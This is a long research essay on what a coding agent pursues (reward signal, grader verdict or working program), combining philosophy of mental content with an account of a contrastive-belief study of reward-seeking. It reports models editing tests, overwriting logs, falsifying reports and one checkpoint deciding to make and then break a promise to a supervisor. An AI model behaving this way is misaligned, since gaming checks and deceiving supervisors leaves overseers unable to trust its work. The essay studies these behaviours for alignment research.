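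The post treats return-seeking as a disposition. An agent counts as seeking return if it generalises in a way that tends to increase return, whether or not it reasons about return. So even a network whose training has only ever provided one final reward can have one of these targets and not the other, if it would respond in the right way to inputs such as an announcement of approval scores. But if two targets would favour the same action on every possible input, they count as the same target on the dispositional account. A representational account could still distinguish them if one network predicted the reward for the whole episode and another predicted the return on the current action.

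### A vending machine in Panama

The dispositional account is closely related to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if they are the best explanation of sufficiently complex behaviour. The best-known version is in Dennett's *True Believers* (1981). His "intentional strategy" is to treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. One starts by assuming perfect rationality and relaxes that assumption where the behaviour requires it. In Dennett's view, a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and over a wide range. He therefore considers belief objective, although one can detect it only by using the strategy.

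The assumption of rationality is the kind of extra assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. Interpretationists also have a good reason to reject the idea that an agent's goal is to do whatever it does. Nobody can write down that reward function without already knowing the policy, so it doesn't help predict anything.

The strategy can still support two interpretations equally well. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, imagines an American vending machine whose detector enters a certain state when someone inserts a US quarter. Some worthless slugs produce the same state, and we count those cases as errors. Someone then moves the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin has the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition as a US quarter. The detector responds to the same objects as before, but the machine's new owners want balboas, so a US quarter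 now counts as a slug. The purposes of the people who build, own and use the machine determine which responses are correct and which are errors.

Similarly, suppose a security team uses an exact copy of the coding agent to find flaws in graders. When the copy exploits a mistaken test, the security team counts it as a success, but the original developers would count it as a failure. The users' purposes determine what each copy is for, but not what the agent pursues in the sense that concerns the developers, since both copies would overwrite an open log equally often.

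Purposes can't settle what the tribe means by "glug", since nobody built the tribe to detect anything. Its members have met only methane, but when someone shows them acetylene, another explosive gas, they call it glug too. This is a mistake if "glug" means methane, but not if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon. Dennett stipulates that nothing in their past behaviour or current dispositions favours either meaning. Both meanings also match real chemical categories, so chemistry can't decide between them. He concludes that until the tribe learns some chemistry, there is no deeper fact about which one they mean.

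The same choice arises when a test is mistaken and an agent writes a program that passes it. Either the agent wants working programs and has made a mistake, or it wants to pass tests and has made no mistake. In the tribe's case, it is stipulated that the behaviour fits both interpretations equally well. For a real network, someone would have to show that its behaviour on other inputs doesn't favour one of them.

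### Realists and a cautious ally

Dennett counts Jerry Fodor, Tyler Burge and Fred Dretske among his realist opponents, who hold that there are facts about content beyond the best interpretation of behaviour. Fodor argues that if a trainer rewards an animal for choosing a green triangle, we can't tell from the reward whether the animal is choosing green things, triangles or only green triangles. He contrasts this with people, who choose based on what they have in mind, which can be just one of these features.

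Dretske wants meanings to have a causal role, so that what a state means helps explain what the system does. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) replies that no system, human or otherwise, tracks meanings in the principled way this requires. He says systems only approximate this ideal, some better than others, just as real bearings only approximate a frictionless one. He challenges realists to identify a feature of more complicated cases that would introduce a new principle for settling content.

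Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, takes a position between the two. He agrees that there is no hidden fact about which of two things an animal believes if no evidence settles it, but he thinks the animal's other behaviour often supplies that evidence. His example is an animal that snaps up flies and sometimes catches a piece of windblown bark. Each time, it might think it is getting a fly, or only something small and dark. If it has other ways of catching flies but ignores every other chance to eat bark, that is a reason to think it wants flies and took the bark by mistake.

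The same method works for the coding agent. Suppose it has already received its pass and has one action left when it finds a bug that no test covers. Across many such cases, an agent that pursues working programs would usually fix the bug, and one that pursues passes would have no reason to.

Bennett also requires that a goal unify behaviour that otherwise has nothing in common. If an animal waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, a simple reflex explains the behaviour. If it runs, swims and climbs in response to different smells and sounds, and these actions have in common only that they tend to get it food, it makes sense to say that it wants food. By this standard, an agent that overwrites the log whenever it sees a particular error message gives very little evidence that it is pursuing a favourable verdict. An agent that edits tests, writes special cases for their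 inputs and misleads a human reviewer gives much better evidence.

He considers the vending machine too simple for talk of error to matter, and points out that it does nothing to get coins. Dennett answers that he deliberately chose a very simple mechanism so that nobody would argue about how to describe it. He also doubts that the requirement of unity can do so much, since one theorist may see a unifying goal where another sees convenient shorthand for a list of reflexes.

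Predicting new behaviour is one way to tell a goal from such a list. Bennett asks what entitles us to expect an animal we have seen run and climb for food to dig for it too, and suggests that evolution or individual learning could justify the expectation. For the coding agent, the justification would presumably have to come from training. But in episodes where the signal, the verdict and the outcome coincided, training rewarded whatever served all three. Those episodes give us reason to expect the agent to find new ways of succeeding when all three agree, but not new ways of getting one without the others.

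### How stable a language model's dispositions are

All this assumes that a language model behaves consistently enough to have a target. Goldstein and Levinstein regard coding agents as striking new evidence on this question. These agents break a large task into parts, debug code across several files, run tests and revise plans that fail. An interpretationist would naturally credit them with beliefs about the code and a desire to meet the user's specification.

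Other features of the agents complicate that description. The user's prompt sets their goals, and each session starts without any memory of the last. Pretraining, fine-tuning, system prompts and user instructions all shape what they do, with no clear order of priority. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat may be instability, since a slight change in wording can greatly change a model's behaviour. They also mention, but do not pursue, the idea that there may be no determinate fact about how our existing mental concepts apply to such systems.

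They suggest two replies to the problem of instability. One is to treat each session as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. In the hospital example, one session would then pursue the verdict and another the outcome, while the network that produces both would have no target of its own. The other reply is to look for a stable goal behind the varied behaviour, such as pleasing the user. That goal might explain why the agent follows the test in an exercise and corrects the program for a hospital, but it would also have to predict the agent's choices in new cases, such as a practice exercise set by a hospital.

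## Testing a model by giving it conflicting beliefs about grader and developer

An observer can't separate an agent's beliefs from its desires by behaviour alone, but can try setting some of the beliefs and seeing what changes. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published a way to do this in July 2026. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour is causally sensitive to its beliefs about what the grader prefers. If the coding agent came to believe that its grader rewards double quotation marks, and wrote more of them as a result, it would be reward-seeking to that extent.

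Under this definition, a model can be reward-seeking to a greater or lesser degree, and only on some inputs. For example, it may track its grader in coding tasks and ignore it in conversation. The definition covers models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models mostly want to please the grader without any further motive, though there is probably a continuous spectrum between the two.

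The simplest way to change a model's belief about the grader is to state the new belief in the prompt. When the researchers did this, models tended to favour the grader's preferences. But the researchers couldn't use the results to compare models, because a capable model may treat the statement as a test and respond to what it thinks the tester wants. In one set-up, GPT-5.5 shifted its coding style towards the grader's stated preference over the users' by 40 percentage points. When the researchers added a short label calling the task a "subtle bug", it shifted 5 points the other way.

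They therefore instilled the beliefs by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) on invented documents. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents for each belief, including news articles, memos and academic papers that present the made-up preference as fact. In one invented transcript, OpenAI's chief executive calls double quotation marks a commitment. The documents describe only what each party wants, because a model trained on examples of AI models complying might simply copy the behaviour.

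### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In preliminary experiments, the researchers took models they had already trained to please a particular party and gave each one documents about only one party. A sound test should have found the largest shift when the documents described the party the model was trained to please, but the shift was about the same whichever party they described.

The models' reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read about a fictional EU regulation that required list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it wrote list comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer. An agent would have especially good grounds for such an inference if, throughout its training, whatever the grader approved of was also what the developers wanted.

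The contrastive version blocks the inference by putting two parties in open conflict. One copy of the model reads that the grader prefers list comprehensions and the developer prefers for-loops, which build the same list step by step. Another copy of the same model reads the reverse. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. OpenAI's summary of the study, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the grader gap as the difference between the two copies' rates of using the feature. The full study mostly uses log-odds:

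Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − logit R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

Here G is the grader, D is the developer or another opposing party, and R is the share of outputs with feature f. The logit of R is ln(R/(1 − R)), the same log-odds as in the three-weight model. A positive gap favours the grader. The researchers add one imaginary output with the feature and one without, so that the logit stays finite when R would otherwise be 0% or 100%.

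The three-weight model helps to show what the gap measures. Call the weights on signal, verdict and outcome s, v and o, and suppose the agent also has a habit of writing comprehensions that adds h to their log-odds. If the documents say that the grader prefers comprehensions and the developer prefers loops, the log-odds of a comprehension are h + (s + v − o). If they say the reverse, the log-odds are h − (s + v − o). Subtracting one from the other removes the habit:

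Δ = 2(s + v − o)

The gap is 2.4 for the agent with weights of 1.7, 1.4 and 1.9, and −1.6 for the agent with weights of 1.0, 1.1 and 2.9. These agents had identical training records, so in this idealised case the method would reveal a difference that the records don't contain. The calculation assumes that the documents change only the agent's predictions about each style, not its three weights.

### Models trained to please a known party

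To check the method, the researchers needed models whose preferences they already knew. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they collected runs in which the model put the chosen party's wishes ahead of the others', rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be its own aim, and trained it on the edited runs.

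On short Python tasks, each version of the model favoured the preferences of the party it was trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed the rate of list comprehensions by 81 percentage points. On three further sets of coding tasks, the versions trained to please the grader and leadership again favoured the expected party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

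Højmark and colleagues blame the version trained to please users rather than the method. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already leans towards the grader, and the training moved the gap towards users on all four sets of tasks. They also say that this version had learned its preference least well. When asked directly, it named users as its priority 82% of the time, while the other versions named their own parties 94% and 99% of the time. Its actions support that explanation less. In new scenarios like those it was trained on, it did what users wanted 72% of the time, while the other two versions did what their own parties wanted 67% and 70% of the time. The check is therefore better evidence that the method detects changes in a model's leanings than that a gap above zero means the model favours the grader overall.

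### Coding style over OpenAI's o3 training run

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They used three coding style choices: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The four parties (grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) form six pairs. Each combination of style choice and pair needs two copies with opposite beliefs, which makes 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

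Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the other three parties grew between the early and late checkpoints. The estimated probability of a real increase, given the sampled outputs, rounds to 1.000 in each case. The gaps among the other three changed much less, although the estimated probability that the gap between users and EU law grew was 0.98. The pattern varied between tasks. When the coding task included an ethical dilemma, for example, the estimated probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 0.17.

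Later checkpoints might follow the documents more often only because they recall them more often. In the ten added sets of tasks, which place the coding in scenarios such as falsifying a report, about 11% of the late checkpoint's longest chains of reasoning mentioned the documents' claims, compared with 1% of the early checkpoint's. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only outputs whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, and the grader gap still grew. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs on each of those ten sets, so the comparison relies on few and unusual cases.

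Recall was also uneven, with the o3 checkpoints' reasoning hardly ever mentioning what users, the leadership or EU law preferred. In one published example, the late checkpoint recalls that the grader likes single quotation marks and uses them without mentioning that the leadership wants double ones. This is weaker evidence that the model prefers the grader than a case where it considers both wishes and follows the grader's. The unevenness may itself come from reward-seeking, since models trained to please a party also remembered that party's preferences best.

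All this evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also point out that something they didn't test, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, might influence the model more than the grader does.

### Keeping and breaking promises

An agent that cared only about writing working programs would lose nothing by using either kind of quotation mark, and might defer to the grader just to break the tie. The researchers therefore ran a version in which following the grader could mean breaking a promise. An agent needs a particular tool to finish a programming task, but a supervisor will grant access only if the agent promises never to use the tool. Once it has promised, the agent can either keep its word and leave the task unfinished or use the tool to finish it.

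One copy of each checkpoint read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy read the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise when the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise when the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, the difference in log-odds is ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91) = 1.90 − (−2.31) ≈ 4.2. The odds of breaking the promise are therefore about 68 times as high when the model believes the grader rewards finishing. For the early checkpoint, they are about twice as high.

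The late checkpoint's two rates are informative because other aims predict different rates. A model that aimed only to finish programs would break the promise under both beliefs, and a model committed to keeping its word would break it under neither. A model that deferred to the leadership would break it mainly when the grader rewarded honesty, because then the leadership wanted the task finished. The late checkpoint instead broke it mainly when the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. In one run, it recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and decided to make the promise and break it.

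The same fine-tuned copies showed a similar pattern in a task where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. Which of the two beliefs a copy had been given made little difference to its behaviour at the early checkpoint and a large difference at the late one. By Bennett's standard, this counts in favour of the model having a goal, because one preference predicts its behaviour in two quite different situations.

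### Models trained to cheat on tests

Redwood Research separately used reinforcement learning to train two models on coding tasks that the models could pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to both trained models and to the unmodified versions. On short Python tasks, the average gap in list comprehensions in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points before training to 86 after for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer. Redwood's researchers had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b started reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly.

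The invented documents contain nothing about editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't explain why the models also changed their coding style to suit the grader. This suggests that training on one kind of cheating gave the models, gpt-oss-120b in particular, a broader tendency to do what they think the grader wants.

Some behaviour that looks aimed at a grader may be habit. In the online discussion *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, one participant argues that Anthropic's Claude Opus sometimes acts on an "overpowering urge" to appear successful. The participant says that the model readily accepts that the user dislikes this behaviour but is nearly impossible to stop, which would be odd if it were trying to satisfy the user or even a gullible judge. Another participant, who worked on the contrastive study, cites that study as more rigorous evidence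 that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants.

Both could be right, since the study didn't test Claude Opus. The contrastive method is also designed to exclude habits of this kind. In the three-weight model, the habit h cancels out of the gap however strong it is. If years of reward had taught a network to look successful whatever it believed about the grader, its gap would be zero.

### What the gap leaves together

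In the formula Δ = 2(s + v − o), the weights on the signal (s) and the verdict (v) appear only as a sum. An agent with s, v and o weights of 3.1, 0 and 1.9 therefore has the same gap as one with weights of 0, 3.1 and 1.9. Both write working programs 99.3% of the time in training. But when the script that records verdicts has crashed, the agent with a weight of 3.1 on the signal overwrites the log 77% of the time, while the other does so less than 1% of the time.

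In the documents, the grader conflicts with users, the developer or EU law, but never with the number that the grader's verdict produces. Alexander Meinke, who supervised the study, accepts in an online comment that his notion of reward-seeking doesn't specify how a model thinks about reward. It might think about what the grader wants, what will update its weights or what number a particular memory location holds. He only wants to distinguish models that think about reward and optimise for it from those that merely earn it.

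Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes encouraging AI systems to cooperate by giving them harmless things they want. What developers would have to provide depends on the model's target. If a model wants a high score from a grader, developers can provide one without changing the deployed model's weights. But a score without a weight update won't satisfy a model that wants training to reinforce its behaviour.

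The method could be extended to this case with documents in which the grader approves of one coding style but the recorded score is higher for the other. For the two agents above, the resulting gap would be 2(s − v), or 6.2 for one and −6.2 for the other. But a real network may have a single representation for both the verdict and the score. Documents that distinguish the two might then create the distinction in the network instead of revealing which one was already its target.

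The test also only partly represents the intended outcome. The documents describe what OpenAI's leadership says it prefers, whereas the developers in the running example want a working program. An agent that cared only about working programs would be indifferent to the leadership's views on quotation marks, so its gap on coding style would be about zero.

### Candidates that have always coincided

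None of these models is known to have trained only on episodes in which the candidate targets coincided. The versions of gpt-oss-120b trained to please a known party learned from scenarios in which the parties openly disagreed. The models that edited tests earned reward for programs that passed without solving the task. Højmark and colleagues note that reward hacking is common in large-scale reinforcement learning on code, so o3's training probably included episodes that rewarded passing tests over writing code that worked. Its growing grader gap may reflect such episodes. If so, the gap is weak evidence about what a network would pursue if the candidate targets had never diverged in training.

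The method could still be used on a network trained only on episodes where the grader's verdict and the developer's wishes coincided. The fine-tuning only trains the network to predict the next word in the documents, so it doesn't reward favoring either one. If the network then strongly favored the grader's verdict across many tasks, that would be evidence that it already treated the two differently.

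A gap near zero would be much harder to interpret, so the method can provide evidence that a network has a target but is poorly suited to showing that it has none. The network might have no target, but it might also have failed to recall the documents, or its concept of the grader might not match the one in the documents. The researchers had to adjust their documents and training settings extensively before they got reliable results, and they say that a null result on a new model could simply mean that the set-up was unsuitable. Even in the three-weight model, an agent with weights of 1.25, 1.25 and 2.5 has a gap of exactly zero, although its probability of overwriting the log is definite.

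### Whether fine-tuning changes the answer

Fine-tuning a frozen network changes its weights. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they assume the documents change only the intended beliefs. Suppose someone gives the commuter who always takes the 8:05 a stack of articles reporting that another train is now faster, and she switches. Her switch suggests that she cared about speed all along, unless reading so much about journey times made her start caring about it.

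In the three-weight model, the swap cancels a habit but does not cancel a change in the weights. The agent with weights of 1.0, 1.1 and 2.9 has a gap of −1.6, which favours the developer. If reading thousands of documents about graders adds 1 to the weight on the verdict in both copies, the gap becomes 0.4, and the agent appears to favour the grader.

The study contains signs of such side effects. Both sets of documents made the early o3 checkpoint break promises much less often than before, even the set in which the grader rewards finishing the task. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. The versions of gpt-oss-120b trained to please a known party also lost some of what they had learned. They chose their own party's preferred action 67% to 72% of the time before the fine-tuning and only 37% to 46% afterwards, though still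 about three times as often as any other party's. Redwood's gpt-oss-120b had learned to pass tasks by editing test files, but after the fine-tuning it edited them in only 2% of runs, the same as the unmodified model. It still got an impossible test to pass in 39% of runs, compared with 16% for the unmodified model.

So some of the original disposition survives, and the method can detect it. The results seem fairly repeatable. When the researchers fine-tuned a smaller model five times on different samples of documents, the final rates of list comprehensions ranged only from 82% to 86%. But any two samples shared more than 80% of their documents, and comparing runs would not reveal a side effect that occurs in all of them.

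Another worry is that future models may notice that the implanted beliefs are false and hide how they would otherwise behave. The researchers searched about 80,000 outputs and found only one in which a model seemed to suspect that the beliefs were false, but the search could catch only doubts that a model put into words.

The dispositional account is about what the frozen network would do, but the fine-tuned copies show how it behaves after being trained on new documents. That behaviour depends partly on the original weights, along with the documents and the training procedure, so it reveals something about the original network. Whether it reveals what that network pursues depends on how much of the behaviour the documents created. One way to find out would be to compare the original and fine-tuned models on a broad range of unrelated tasks, which the researchers did not do.

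Comparing checkpoints avoids part of the problem. Every checkpoint was given the same documents, so a bias in the documents alone can't explain why the gap grew. But the same documents may affect a more heavily trained network differently, and the late o3 checkpoint's reasoning mentioned them more often.

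## What an internal state stands for when its causes always occur together

The contrastive method is a way to infer what an agent pursues from its behaviour. On the representational account, behaviour is only evidence of what the agent pursues, because two agents could act alike on every input and still be guided by internal states that stand for different things.

Suppose two coding agents run the tests on each draft of a program and submit the draft if it passes. In the one-step agent, a state that registers the pass triggers the submission directly. In the two-step agent, that state activates a second state, which stands for a working program and triggers the submission. Both agents submit the same drafts, including a broken program that passes a faulty test. In that case, only the two-step agent has made an error, because it represented the broken program as working.

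The phrase "which stands for a working program" is a problem because the extra state is active exactly when the state that registers the pass is active. Something other than timing must therefore make the extra state stand for a working program rather than a pass. In philosophy, a theory of content explains what makes a state stand for one thing rather than another.

### Apparent and internal objectives

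*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) similarly distinguishes two kinds of objective. A system's behavioural objective is the one it appears to optimise, which a perfect method for inferring goals from behaviour would recover. Its mesa-objective is the one it actually uses to choose between possible outputs.

Only an optimiser has a mesa-objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective function represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a good shape, but the cap itself does not search. Its behavioural objective is just to behave like a bottle cap, which is as uninformative as the goal in Armstrong and Mindermann's two-line pair.

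Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Rewarding it for reaching a door is then the same as rewarding it for reaching something red. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might head for either. They argue that the mesa-objective depends entirely on the agent's internal workings, since the reward no longer affects its actions once training ends. They expect the agent to pursue that objective more robustly than the original one in new kinds of maze.

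This expectation has limits. An agent that ranks paths by how close they get to a door will perform badly if it can't recognise a blue door as a door. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective, and a coding agent might not search at all.

Even if researchers found a search inside the coding agent, its objective function would be arithmetic, such as "rank each draft by the activity of state X", and they would still have to work out what X stands for. Suppose X becomes active when the agent examines a good draft, and the agent submits the draft if X is active enough and revises it otherwise. In training, the drafts that activate X almost always work, pass the tests and earn a 1 in the log.

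### Causes that can't be pulled apart

The simplest theory is that a state stands for whatever causes it or reliably occurs with it. In training, this theory produces an exact tie between working, passing and earning a 1. If 993 of every 1,000 drafts that activate X work, the same 993 pass and earn a 1. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out more generally that covariance can't determine content, because an internal state can covary with distant objects, intermediate causes, background conditions and the circumstances that produce errors.

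A state can stand for something that didn't cause it, as a thought about tomorrow does, so requiring causation as well as correlation doesn't break the tie. If X becomes active while the agent is reading its draft, the pass and the log entry come later and can't have caused it, but X could still stand for either of them.

A simple causal theory also has difficulty explaining error. If a fox in poor light makes someone think "dog", the theory implies that the thought was about dogs or foxes all along, and was therefore correct. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Likewise, if a broken program that passes a mistaken test activates X, the theory implies that X was about working programs or programs that pass mistaken tests, so the agent hasn't misjudged anything.

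Fodor's solution, asymmetric dependence, has three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out. A state stands for dogs if:

1. it is a law that dogs cause the state;
2. anything else that causes the state does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at a given moment, and is not just a matter of one link having been learned from the other.

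We can apply this to X by considering what would happen if one causal link broke at a time. If X gets all its information from the test results, breaking the link between passing and X would also stop working programs from activating X. But if the link between working and passing broke, perhaps because the suite was full of mistaken tests, passing programs would still activate X. X therefore stands for a pass, because the link from working programs to X depends on the link from passing programs to X, and not the reverse.

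That answer holds only if X has a single source. If X also draws on the problem statement and on examples the agent tries itself, each source can sustain X without the others. There may then be no link that all the others depend on, in which case Fodor's conditions give X no content.

Fodor's conditions also fail when nothing distinguishes two causes. The encyclopedia's example is jade, a name that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once couldn't tell apart. Anything that stopped jadeite from prompting the thought would have stopped nephrite too, and the reverse, so by these conditions the thought was about neither. If an agent had one combined prediction for a pass and a 1 in the log, that prediction would also be about neither.

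Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raise another problem, which especially affects neural networks. A well-placed electrode could activate almost any brain state, whether or not dogs could activate it. Researchers can similarly activate a state in a network by editing its numbers directly. The link between the edit and the state doesn't depend on programs or tests, so the second condition would fail for nearly every state that researchers can edit.

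### What training selected

According to teleological theories, a state's content depends on its function, or on the function of the system that produces or uses it. Something's function is what it was selected for. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping explains why natural selection preserved hearts. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a suitable kind of selection, since it keeps the weights that reduce a model's errors. The coding agent's training keeps the weights that raise the reward.

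Fodor's best-known objection is about a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. If all such things in the frog's pond were flies, snapping at flies and snapping at small dark things would have benefited it equally, and selection couldn't have favoured one over the other. Fodor knew this was unrealistic for ponds, but the coding agent's training is defined so that its candidate targets always occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes several ways round the objection, which lead to different answers for X.

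Karen Neander argues that what a state stands for depends on what the system can respond to. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to nutritional value. Its state therefore stands for something small, dark and moving. To rule out the state standing for light on the retina, Neander adds that when a system responds to one thing as a means of responding to another, the state stands for the second thing.

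Suppose the agent runs the tests and reads "all tests passed". By responding to this message, the agent responds to its cause, which was a match between the program's answers and those listed in the tests. The message did not depend on whether the listed answers are right or how the program behaves on other inputs. So on Neander's account, X stands for something close to the verdict. However, her theory is about perception, and it fits a state used to read test results better than one used to evaluate a draft.

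Ruth Millikan puts more weight on how a system uses a state. *Teleosemantics*, by David Papineau, discusses the example of vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. Each call's truth condition is the circumstance in which the monkeys' response to it would help them survive.

On Millikan's view, a state can stand for something the animal can't detect. Paul Pietroski imagines creatures called kimu, which see a red glow at dawn and climb the nearest hill to enjoy it. This happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, and selection preserves the habit only for that reason. Pietroski thinks it is absurd to say that the state the glow causes in the kimu is about snorf, which they may never have seen. Millikan accepts that it stands for there being fewer snorf in that direction.

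By the same reasoning, X could stand for the condition that made submitting a draft beneficial, even if the agent can't detect that condition. But several conditions did this, each leading to the next. The program worked, so it passed, so the log contained a 1, so the update strengthened the weights. The encyclopedia describes a similar chain in antelopes whose altered haemoglobin took up more oxygen, which let them reach higher ground, where they found better pasture and became healthier. Each step helps explain why selection preserved the haemoglobin. Unless something singles out one step as the function, Millikan's account doesn't determine which condition X stands for.

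Papineau holds that a desire's content is the effect it was selected to produce. If there is a chain of such effects, the content is the most immediate one at the level where the desire appears as an unanalysed component. This rule is meant to make a desire for food about food rather than nutrients. Applied to the state that drives the coding agent, it seems to favour the working program, which comes before the pass and the log entry. But submitting a certain piece of text comes earlier still, and philosophers dispute whether the rule settles such cases.

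All these theories let physically identical systems have different contents, because content depends partly on history. In the running example, the second team took its reward from an infallible programmer's inspection and ended up with exactly the same weights as the first team. Training selected X in the first team's network by way of tests and a log, which played no part in the second team's training. X could therefore stand for a pass in the first network and a working program in the second, although both would overwrite an open log with the same probability. If someone happened to generate the same weights at random, X would stand for nothing. Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of Davidson that arises by accident in a swamp, raises the same difficulty for theories of human thought.

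So a developer who used one of these theories to establish X's content might learn more about the network's past than about its future behavior. The content would determine whether submitting a broken program counted as a mistake, but not how often the agent would submit one.

### Robust outcomes

Nicholas Shea's theory depends less on remote history. Shea argues that, at least in many central cases in cognitive science, a system's outputs count as successes when they are its task functions. A task function is usually an outcome that the system produces robustly, in response to different inputs and in varied conditions, and that some process such as learning has stabilised. A plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes only just meets the robustness condition, and it would not meet it if it responded to temperature alone.

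Training stabilised working programs, passes and 1s in the log equally, since every update that strengthened one strengthened the others. Shea's robustness requirement could distinguish them, because it covers conditions that the agent didn't meet in training. Suppose the testing script crashes after the agent has written a working program. An agent that restarts the script, tries another one and asks for help produces passes more robustly than one that stops once the program works. Using robustness this way brings Shea's account closer to the dispositional one, and a developer would still have to decide which obstacles are relevant.

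Shea also allows that a system can get its function from deliberate design instead of learning. The coding agent's developers designed it to write working programs, so on this view there is a reason to say its internal state stands for the outcome rather than the signal or the verdict.

### Training as a way of fixing a label

Saul Kripke held that a name refers to whatever someone originally gave it to, and that later speakers inherit this reference even if most of what they believe about the bearer is false. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021) adapt this theory and suggest that training can play the part of the original naming. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that learns to classify loan applicants from cases that people have labelled "high risk" or "low risk". On this view, its outputs are about high risk because they were scored against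 that property during training.

The output might stand for the property that all cases with the same label share, or for the property that the person labelling them intended to mark. Suppose a coding agent says "ready" before it submits a draft, and training rewards this when the log contains a 1. The rewarded drafts all worked, passed and earned a 1, so they share three properties, and the first interpretation doesn't choose between them. The intended property is that the program works.

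Mistakes in training could change the property that the rewarded drafts share without changing the intended one. If a few broken programs had passed mistaken tests, the rewarded drafts would all still have passed and earned a 1, but not all of them would have worked. The shared property would then no longer include working. Cappelen and Dever raise a similar case, in which a programmer wrongly labels three reliable borrowers as high risk. They ask whether the program has learned "high risk" or "high risk or one of these three".

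They recommend choosing the version that would give the people interpreting the system the most knowledge. Where the tests are sound, people learn more by taking "ready" to mean "works" than by taking it to mean "will pass". Where many tests are mistaken and the agent follows them, "works" would often be false, so "will pass" might provide more knowledge. The meaning of "ready" can therefore depend on where people use the agent, much as the correct coin for Dennett's vending machine changes when the machine moves to Panama.

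This is a reasonable way to decide what a tool's messages mean, which is what Cappelen and Dever set out to explain. It is less plausible as an account of what the agent pursues, because moving the agent to a company with worse tests wouldn't change anything inside it. Hubinger and colleagues would look only at the agent's internal workings, which Cappelen and Dever think are the wrong place to look for what an output is about.

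Another response is to accept the ties. Karl Bergman defends "indeterminacy realism", the view that some representations have indeterminate content. He compares this to vagueness, which doesn't make words useless. There may be no exact height at which people become tall, but a very short person is definitely not tall. Similarly, X definitely doesn't stand for good weather, even if nothing makes it stand for a working program rather than a pass. Bergman also argues that this indeterminacy need not spread to beliefs and desires, so defenders of definite targets could reply that a capable coding agent is more like a person than a frog. They would need evidence that the agent has beliefs and desires of the relevant kind.

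### Bacteria that follow a magnet

Such evidence might resemble Fred Dretske's example of magnetic bacteria. These ocean bacteria can't survive in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer them downwards, towards sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death.

A magnet that leads the bacteria into oxygen-rich water has fooled them only if their internal magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-poor conditions. If the function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the internal magnets worked perfectly and the bacteria were just unlucky. Natural selection is consistent with both descriptions, because the bacteria found oxygen-poor conditions by following the field.

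A mistaken test plays the same role for the coding agent as the bar magnet does for the bacteria. When a mistaken test passes a broken program, an agent that judges its drafts only by running the tests will submit it. One can then say either that the internal state X misrepresented the program or that X correctly registered a pass.

Giving the bacteria a second detector wouldn't settle what their internal state indicates. If they could also sense dim light, the state might indicate either oxygen-poor conditions or "magnetic north or reduced light". Dretske therefore proposed in 1986 that a creature with determinate content must be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant condition. There is then no limit to the nearby clues it could use, and the distant condition is all they have in common.

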